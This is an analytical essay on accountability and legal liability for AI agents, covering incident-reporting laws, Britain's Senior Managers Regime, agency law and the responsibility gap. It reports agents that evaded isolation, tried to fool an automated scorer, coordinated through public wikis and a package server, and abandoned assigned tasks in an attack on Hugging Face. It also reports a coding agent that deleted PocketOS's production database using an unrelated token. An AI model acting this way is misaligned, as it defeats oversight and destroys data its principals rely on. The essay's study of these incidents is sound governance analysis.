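After the Medicare case, OpenAI promised to notify affected parties immediately and extended its search for other breaches back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). By the October hearing, it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Kwon also said that an alarm now sounds if a model in training uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. He said this let OpenAI warn the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours. The improvement from 12 weeks to two days is large, but it is one case, and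 the company was under intense scrutiny at the time.

Nguyen and colleagues object to calling any of this the work of "rogue" agents. They argue that OpenAI's managers set the goals and safeguards, so investigators should begin with the managers' decisions, and that beginning with the model's behaviour risks making the company's defence for it. They also consider it significant that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes, although the timing alone doesn't establish why it fired them.

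Treating the outputs as "simply the result" of human decisions puts responsibility in the right place but goes too far, because a manager needs to know what made the agents so persistent to decide what would prevent another attack. Several American authorities are now investigating, including a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and the attorneys general of California, Alabama and Montana. Some of them, unlike METR, can compel a company to hand over internal messages.

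### Duties to report and to accept audits

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is one of the first laws to require frontier developers to report incidents. A developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The limit is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, in which case the report goes to a suitable authority such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

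- Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), or their theft or alteration, that causes death or injury.
- Harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.
- Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury.
- A model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

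The 15-day limit almost certainly didn't apply to the Medicare breach, because nobody was hurt and the agent's conduct doesn't seem to fit the definition of deception. If it had applied, OpenAI would have had to report the breach by 27 August, two weeks before it did, and the report would have gone to California, not Australia. It is less clear whether the limit applied to the Hugging Face attack. The agents tried to fool an automated scorer and evaded their isolation, but lawyers could argue over whether they deceived OpenAI itself and how much the attack showed about catastrophic risk.

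SB 53 also addresses warnings that don't reach a company's leadership. It protects employees who work on these risks when they report serious dangers, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous channel whose reports reach officers and directors. This would help people like the OpenAI team that saw the first message board in May, provided they realised that what they saw mattered.

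The Next Web pointed out that Europe's rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI used it only internally. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) described agents using public wikis as message boards. After that report, OpenAI conceded in September that companies had no established standard for what to disclose, according to CTech.

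A company can report an incident only if it notices the incident and recognises that it qualifies. Audits, the subject of Illinois's SB 315, don't have to wait for that. An auditor can ask to see last month's alarms and check whether staff handled them as the company's framework requires. But auditors judge a company against its own rules, so if those rules never name a person who can stop a run, the company could pass with the same gap that OpenAI had in June.

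An embedded evaluator would work inside a developer and see its models before release, instead of arriving after an incident. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to this in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. An embedded evaluator might have heard about OpenAI's message board in June, but would have needed access to internal alarms as well as to the models, and the right to tell someone outside the company. The evaluator would also have little more independence than an employee if the company could remove them.

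Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. This structure resembles the three lines model, but with an outside firm doing the auditing. The Associated Press described the accord as a way for the companies to "self-police". It is voluntary, so nobody can enforce it in court.

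METR proposes that companies log every case of serious misbehaviour and that the worst cases be investigated more thoroughly, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the inquiries. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, these researchers would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for earlier examples of the same behaviour. They might also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears, which would test the suspicion that OpenAI's rewards taught its agents to break rules.

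METR made this proposal before it investigated the Hugging Face attack, for which OpenAI gave it much less access. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so it suggests publishing the basic facts first. There would be many incidents to investigate, since METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 had already documented 44 in which developers' agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

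### Companies that only deploy agents

Most companies that use agents don't train them. They can't examine the training data or change the model, and few have a safety team. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published guidance for them in January 2026, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It asks organisations to do four things:

- Assess the risks before deployment and limit them, for instance by restricting an agent's tools and data.
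- Make people meaningfully accountable, with clear duties and points at which a person must approve an action.
- Use technical controls throughout the agent's life, including testing and monitoring.
- Give users the information and training they need to use the agent responsibly.

The second of these comes closest to dividing duties. Decision-makers set the goals and limits for using agents, product teams design and test them, security staff protect them, and users follow the rules for their use. The company should also set out in its contracts what the model's developer and tool suppliers will do. For example, a firm that buys an agent to answer customers' emails might agree that the supplier will report security flaws within a day, while the firm decides which refunds the agent may approve.

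The framework is voluntary, and a small firm can't follow it in the same way as a bank. If one person chooses the agent, sets its permissions and reads its records, no one independent can challenge their decisions. A firm like this probably gains more from narrow permissions than from a chart of responsibilities, because permissions still limit the agent when that person is away.

### Britain's Senior Managers Regime

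After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators struggled to hold individual bankers responsible for decisions that had passed through committees. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which has covered banks since 2016 and most other financial firms since 2019. Regulators must approve senior managers before they take the job. Each manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and a bank must keep a map showing how its managers' duties fit together, so that any gaps are visible.

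A regulator can penalise a manager if it proves that:

- the firm broke a regulatory requirement;
- the manager was responsible for the activity in which this happened; and
- the manager did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably have taken to prevent it.

The regulator doesn't have to prove that the manager knew about the breach. The test resembles the "should have known" rule for military commanders in this respect, but it applies even if nobody committed a crime.

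A case at the British bank TSB shows how responsibility might work with agents. In 2018, TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. Sabis, a company in the same group, had built and run the system. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. He was entitled to delegate the work, but the regulator found that he hadn't done enough to make sure TSB tested Sabis's assurances that it was ready. A manager who accepts an agent's report that its work is finished without checking it makes a similar mistake.

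OpenAI's incidents suggest that a named manager would need to be responsible for each of three decisions: whether to stop a run after an alarm, whether to restart it, and when to tell outsiders. The advice of 27 June would then have gone to someone who had to accept or reject it. The manager responsible for notifying outsiders would have known in August that they would have to explain the 29 days. That responsibility gives a manager a strong reason to ask questions early. Personal consequences may also influence a very rich company more than fines do. The AI researcher Toby Walsh made this argument in November when he called for the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable.

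The evidence from banking is encouraging but weak. When the Prudential Regulation Authority evaluated the regime in 2020, about 95% of the firms it surveyed said the regime had improved individuals' behaviour. But those firms were answering their own regulator, and there is no comparable group of British banks outside the regime to compare them with. Penalties like Abarca's have been rare, which could mean that managers now behave well or that these cases are hard to prove.

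The regime also creates paperwork, and the British government proposed in 2025 to halve its administrative burden. A worried manager may spend more time documenting reasonable steps than taking them, and may be slower to admit a mistake. Australia's proposed protection for prompt reporting would reduce that delay.

A more serious objection is that banking supervisors can draw on decades of practice when they decide what a reasonable manager would have done, and much of that practice doesn't exist yet for agents. In May 2026, few people would have predicted that test agents would use a package server as a message board, but a tribunal judging the case afterwards might find the danger obvious. The two courts that disagreed about Bemba had the same difficulty.

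A company could also give the duty to the wrong person. If the head of safety signs the statement of responsibilities but only the chief executive can delay a training run, the head of safety will take the blame for decisions they couldn't make. Military law avoids this by making a commander's responsibility depend on whether they had effective control. An AI regulator could apply that test and refuse to approve anyone who lacks the power to stop the runs they answer for.

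It is easier to justify copying the written statements than the personal fines. The statements require no agreement about what counts as reasonable, and they would have been useful on 27 June even if nobody had faced a penalty. A developer could adopt them without waiting for a law. Outsiders would still need a regulator or auditor to check, perhaps with a test alarm at night, that the named person answers the phone and can halt the run.

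## Who is legally responsible when an agent exceeds its authority?

A company can decide in advance which of its managers answers for its agents, but that decision doesn't determine whom an outsider can sue. Courts have long-established rules for human agents who exceed their authority, but only some of them work when the agent is software, because others depend on the agent being a person.

### The PocketOS deletion

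PocketOS is a small company that makes reservation, payment and vehicle-tracking software for car-rental firms. In April 2026 it was using Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing changes. Crane gives the founder's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent ran into a credential problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It used an access token (a kind of digital key) found in a file unrelated to its task. The volume held the live customer database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

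Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also delete data. The latest backup he could recover was three months old. The next morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day rebuilding the records from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the database, according to the company's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The lasting damage was therefore smaller than Crane feared when he wrote, though his customers still lost working time.

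The agent afterwards quoted a rule in its instructions against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user requested them. Read literally, the rule covered only git, a program that tracks changes to code, and not databases. But actual authority depends on what a reasonable agent would think the principal wanted, and no reasonable agent given a routine job in a test system would think it was allowed to delete a storage volume without checking what was on it.

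### If an employee had done it

If a junior engineer at PocketOS had done the same thing without actual authority, Railway might argue that it was entitled to obey her because she had apparent authority. Apparent authority binds a principal when an outsider reasonably believes that someone has authority and the belief is traceable to something the principal communicated.

DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* describes two cases that mark the limits of this rule. In one, from 1917, Thomas Edison's record company had told its agent to hire singers only on terms that tied their pay to the revenue from each recital. He hired them on ordinary terms, and the court held the company to those terms because the singers had no reason to suspect the restriction. In the other, from 2006, a man bought about $115,000 worth of scrap railcars using an email address at a company where he held no position. The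 company didn't have to pay, because lending someone an email address doesn't suggest that he can make such purchases.

Railway, like the singers, couldn't see the limits that PocketOS had set. A token that can delete data is also better evidence of authority than an email address. Railway would probably have a good defense if PocketOS complained only that the engineer lacked permission, but it would still have to answer complaints about the design of its tokens. Apparent authority also doesn't change what PocketOS owes its own customers.

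A principal can also accept an unauthorised act afterwards. DeMott's *Ratification* explains that this acceptance, called ratification, binds the principal as if the agent had been authorised all along. Crane did the opposite, complaining publicly to Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. But if the engineer had bought a bigger storage plan without permission and Crane had knowingly kept using it, Crane would probably have ratified the purchase and owed the price. A principal can ratify only what someone did, or claimed to do, as its agent. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* summarises a case about unauthorised text-message advertising in which a US appeals court applied this limit.

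PocketOS might also have to pay for harm the engineer did to others. An employer is liable for torts (civil wrongs such as negligence) that employees commit within the scope of their employment, even if the employer was careful. The scope of employment is wider than the employee's authority. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement, an act falls outside it only when it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee doesn't intend to serve any purpose of the employer. An engineer who deletes the wrong volume while trying to fix a fault is therefore still acting within the scope of her employment, even though she is doing her job badly.

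Lawyers distinguish between a detour, for which an employer is responsible, and a frolic, for which the employer is not. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong quotes the English judge Baron Parke, who held that a master is responsible if a servant on the master's business takes a detour to call on a friend, but not if the servant is on "a frolic of his own". The difference is one of degree. If an employee had carried out the PocketOS deletion, it would be a detour at most, whereas copying the database to sell it for her own profit would look much more like a frolic.

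This liability requires a tort. The rental firms mostly lost time and money, and many courts are reluctant to award damages for negligence that causes only financial loss. The firms might do better to sue PocketOS for breach of contract.

They could also argue that PocketOS was careless. AZ Common Law Causes of Action's *Negligent Hiring, Retention or Supervision* (2011) describes a rule that an Arizona court adopted from the previous Restatement. Under that rule, someone who conducts an activity through agents is liable for harm caused by negligent orders or supervision, or by using "improper persons or instrumentalities" for risky work. PocketOS had left a powerful token where the worker could access it and had no recent backup that it could restore without help.

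Crane's defence would be that Railway never warned him what the token could do. He writes that Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted at all. Abdelwahab disagrees but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the narrower choices obvious. A court would have to decide what a careful company of that size should have checked.

### The agent as an instrument

The actual agent was a program, and DeMott argues that a program can't be an agent in law because it can't hold rights or owe obligations. She was the Restatement's reporter, the scholar responsible for drafting it. In her view a program is an instrument of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine. This changes how most of the rules apply:

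| Rule | Must the agent be a legal person? | Effect in the PocketOS case |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent authority | Yes | Railway can argue more simply that the request was PocketOS's own |
| Ratification | Yes | Keeping something the program bought may still bind PocketOS, as its own conduct |
| Employer's liability for torts | Yes | PocketOS has no employee whose negligence it must pay for |
| Frolic as a defence | Yes | PocketOS can't use it |
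| Negligent supervision | No | A court can judge PocketOS's own care directly |

Losing the frolic defence could matter more in a case like the attack on Hugging Face. Some of OpenAI's agents abandoned their assigned task to help the group. If employees had done that, their employer might argue that they were no longer working for it. In DeMott's view, OpenAI can't make that argument, because a malfunctioning program isn't comparable to an employee on a frolic.

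The instrument rule doesn't always favour the victim. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) sums up the courts' position as "if you use the tool, you own what the tool does". That is roughly right for contracts, since the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, allows a program to form a binding contract without anyone reviewing it. But it is too strong for accidents. A driver whose brakes fail without warning isn't automatically liable for the crash. Likewise, a company whose software does unexpected damage may avoid liability if it took reasonable care, whereas an employer can't avoid liability that way when a careless employee causes the damage.

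Replacing a human agent with a program also leaves the principal with no agent to sue. A human agent has a duty to stay within their authority, so PocketOS could in principle have sued the engineer. Outsiders lose a different protection, described in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026). A human agent who makes a contract without disclosing that they have a principal is personally bound by it, but binding a program would be pointless because it has no money.

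An article in Communications of the ACM argues the opposite, that the law should recognise sufficiently sophisticated programs as legal agents. Courts could then apply a large body of existing law that protects both principals and outsiders. This would restore employer-style liability, which would help victims, but it might also restore the frolic defence. DeMott's comparison with a fax machine is also more strained now than in 2006, when DeMott was writing about programs that worked within limits written into their code. Unlike a fax machine, an agent can now search an unrelated file for a key.

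Desai and Riedl use agency law as a list of harms to prevent rather than applying it directly. They look for ways to prevent those harms in software, partly through the interfaces that programs use to send each other requests. An interface can block a request whatever the agent intends. But this protection depends heavily on the company that builds the interface, as the PocketOS case shows. Deletions made through Railway's website took effect after 48 hours, but the deletion the agent requested through Railway's programming interface was immediate. Railway has since added the same delay to that interface.

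A company that supplies an AI system can be a legal agent even though the system can't. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a California federal court let a job applicant proceed with a discrimination claim against Workday, which sells candidate-screening software, on the theory that the company acted as an agent of the employers using its software. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* describes the court as treating the AI system as the employer's agent, but the defendant is the company.

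### When a company blames the AI

Companies have had little success blaming their software. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about fares after his grandmother's death. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards, although a page it linked to said otherwise. When he sued for the difference, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and awarded him C$650.88 in damages. It found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot's answers were accurate.

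The decision is persuasive, but it came from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts. It also involved a chatbot that only gave wrong information, whereas the agent at PocketOS took action of its own.

California adopted a similar principle in AB 316, which took effect in January 2026. Under the statute, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that the system didn't cause the harm, that no one could have foreseen it, or that others were at fault. If one of PocketOS's customers sued Cursor's maker in California, the company couldn't argue that the model acted autonomously, but it could argue that PocketOS was at fault for leaving the token where it did.

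AB 316 removes a defense but creates no new liability. A claimant still has to prove everything the underlying law requires, and for hacking that generally includes intent or knowledge. Dickinson Wright reports that the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has sued OpenAI under California's computer-access and unfair competition laws. OpenAI is contesting the case, which may show whether a company can "knowingly" enter a computer when its staff didn't know what its agents were doing.

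Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has also objected to companies blaming their software. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that he told a Reuters event on 25 September that he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". He said that when companies had claimed a system was out of control, its records later showed that it had followed instructions. He thinks the FTC's existing powers are sufficient, and suggested that its powers over companies that conceal data breaches might also apply to AI developers.

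Ferguson's claim about the records doesn't fit the evidence from 2026. METR found agents in the Hugging Face attack acknowledging that OpenAI hadn't authorised it, and nobody told PocketOS's agent to delete anything. Ferguson's conclusion doesn't depend on the claim, because a company can be responsible for a tool that ignores its instructions. As Brinsa points out, PocketOS's agent broke its written rules but stayed within the access it had been given.

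Ferguson also sees limits to suppliers' liability. In 2024 he dissented from an FTC case against Rytr, an AI writing service that could generate fake consumer reviews. He argued that a supplier is liable for customers' misuse of its product only if it knows or has reason to know that they will misuse it. His remarks in Austin have no legal force, but they suggest how the FTC might approach its current investigation of AI companies.

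### The AI Agent Accountability Act

The federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Intent is hard to prove against a company that didn't know what its agent was doing. On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. The bill would make both operators and developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

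MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes a bill that would make an operator liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. A developer would be liable for failing to put reasonable safeguards in place if it knew, or had reason to know, that an agent was capable of hacking. Federal and state attorneys general could also ask a court to stop an operator or developer. Murphy said that the heads of large AI companies could face prison.

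Under the test for operators, a court might have to decide whether software had consciously ignored a risk, which is what recklessness normally means. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes a newspaper article in which Hawley instead wrote of users who "deploy the agents in a reckless way". That version is easier to apply because it concerns what a person knew and did.

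The test for developers seems to fit the Hugging Face attack well. OpenAI was measuring its agents' hacking ability and had switched off the usual safeguards, so a court would mainly have to decide whether isolating the agents was reasonable protection. The bill would probably not cover the PocketOS deletion, because it is hard to call it hacking when an agent uses a company's own token on that company's account.

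The bill was still pending on 9 November, according to Dickinson Wright. It is easily confused with the AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced on 21 July (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (CBS News, 2026) describes Warner's plan as a federal registry of trusted agents, which would have to behave like fiduciaries, people with a legal duty of loyalty to those they serve. Hawley has also sponsored the AI LEAD Act with Senator Dick Durbin. It would classify AI systems as products so that people could sue the makers of defective ones (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*).

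### Contracts that make the customer responsible

Legislators are considering making suppliers liable, but suppliers can use contracts to avoid liability. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest AI providers, which it doesn't name, has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

Suppose rental firms won $50,000 from PocketOS and, without a term like this, a court would make the agent's supplier reimburse PocketOS $20,000 because its product was partly at fault. If PocketOS had signed the term and the court enforced it, PocketOS would bear the whole $50,000. The rental firms didn't sign the contract, so they could still sue the supplier directly if the law gave them a claim. The term mainly affects how PocketOS and the supplier split the loss, and a small customer usually can't negotiate it.

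Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, supports holding the customer responsible. His principle is that in a chain of independent parties, whoever receives something chooses whether to act on it. The model can only propose a deletion. The agent software determines whether to request it, and the hosting company's system determines whether to carry it out. Burgess gives ultimate responsibility to the agent's owner, who chose to use the arrangement and usually accepted terms that placed the risk of using it on the owner.

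The principle helps identify every point at which someone could have refused, but it is less convincing as a way to divide a loss. PocketOS didn't know what its token could do when it made the choices Burgess describes, but Railway did. An owner can fairly bear the risk of an agent only if suppliers disclose what the agent will be able to do.

### Defective software in the European Union

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Manufacturers are liable for damage caused by a defect even if they weren't careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider its ability to learn after sale. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour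 should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. That could be very hard with an AI agent, so a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. A manufacturer can't use a contract to escape liability to an injured person. It may have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states can limit that defence.

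The directive would not help PocketOS or the rental firms, even if they were in Europe, because only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or loss of data that they don't use for professional purposes. Crane mentions a Cursor user who asked the tool to find duplicate articles and watched it delete their dissertation and personal data. Someone like that could have a claim. Businesses have to rely on contracts and national negligence law, because in 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have made it easier to bring fault-based claims in AI cases.

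The EU's AI Act instead sets duties that apply before any harm occurs. Providers must design high-risk systems, such as those for screening job applicants or controlling safety in medical devices, so that people can oversee them. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The authority requirement matters most for an on-call engineer who isn't sure whether they may halt someone else's system.

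These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Once the duties apply, they should also affect compensation, because the liability directive requires courts to presume that a product is defective if it doesn't meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the damage in question. A general coding agent like the one at PocketOS will usually fall outside the high-risk category.

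### Is there a responsibility gap?

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines undermine the usual basis for holding anyone responsible. People are responsible for what a machine does, in his view, only if they can predict and control its behaviour. The maker of an ordinary machine can predict its behaviour, and an operator who ignores the manual takes over the responsibility. A learning machine develops rules that its maker didn't write and that neither the maker nor the operator can predict. Matthias concluded that it would be unjust to blame either of them, so society must give up such machines or accept harms for which nobody is responsible.

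The claim that an agent's departure was unforeseeable is weak if a person only needs to foresee the general kind of harm. A dog owner can know that a dog bites without knowing whom it will bite. Nobody at PocketOS, Cursor or Railway foresaw this deletion, but all of them could have foreseen that a coding agent with a powerful token might delete something important. Crane himself lists earlier incidents in which Cursor had done so. As evidence accumulates about how agents overstep, it becomes harder to claim that a departure was unforeseeable.

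Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes the opposite worry, that people will find someone to blame too easily. The nearest human operator takes the blame, as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash, and this protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

Her idea is often applied to the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to take over if the system failed. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software never recognised her as a pedestrian, and it wasn't designed to expect people to cross the road outside a pedestrian crossing. Uber disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its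 own system was driving. Some months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one.

Investigators concluded that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. They listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

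Vasquez was partly at fault, since watching the road was her job. But Uber had assigned her alone to a monotonous task that people are known to do badly, and relied on her as the main protection against its software's mistakes. Companies could put the people who oversee their agents in a similar position. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate hearing that agents often do too much, too fast, for humans to supervise in detail. If he is right, a law that only requires a human overseer may be more useful for identifying a defendant than for preventing harm.

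A common reply to both Matthias and Elish is that responsibility can rest with those who give an agent its authority and profit from its work. In an essay cited by the Casualty Actuarial Society, the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin similarly argue that because AI agents have no intentions, the law should assign responsibility to the people or companies in the position of principal. Employers already pay for employees' mistakes that they didn't predict, partly because they chose to work through others and gain from doing so. The same reasoning can apply to software, although the current rule on employers doesn't cover it.

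This closes the gap for compensation but doesn't settle how to divide the cost. PocketOS, Cursor, Anthropic and Railway all profited from the arrangement. A fair division would also depend on who could have prevented the loss and how easily. Railway could have delayed the deletion, as it now does, and PocketOS could have kept a separate backup. The makers of the agent and the model were best placed to stop the agent from guessing.

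Criminal responsibility is harder to shift to a company than financial responsibility. Uber, which ran the tests, settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death, but only Vasquez was criminally charged. Hawley and Murphy propose criminal liability for developers, which could make companies and executives criminally liable too if prosecutors can prove what they knew.
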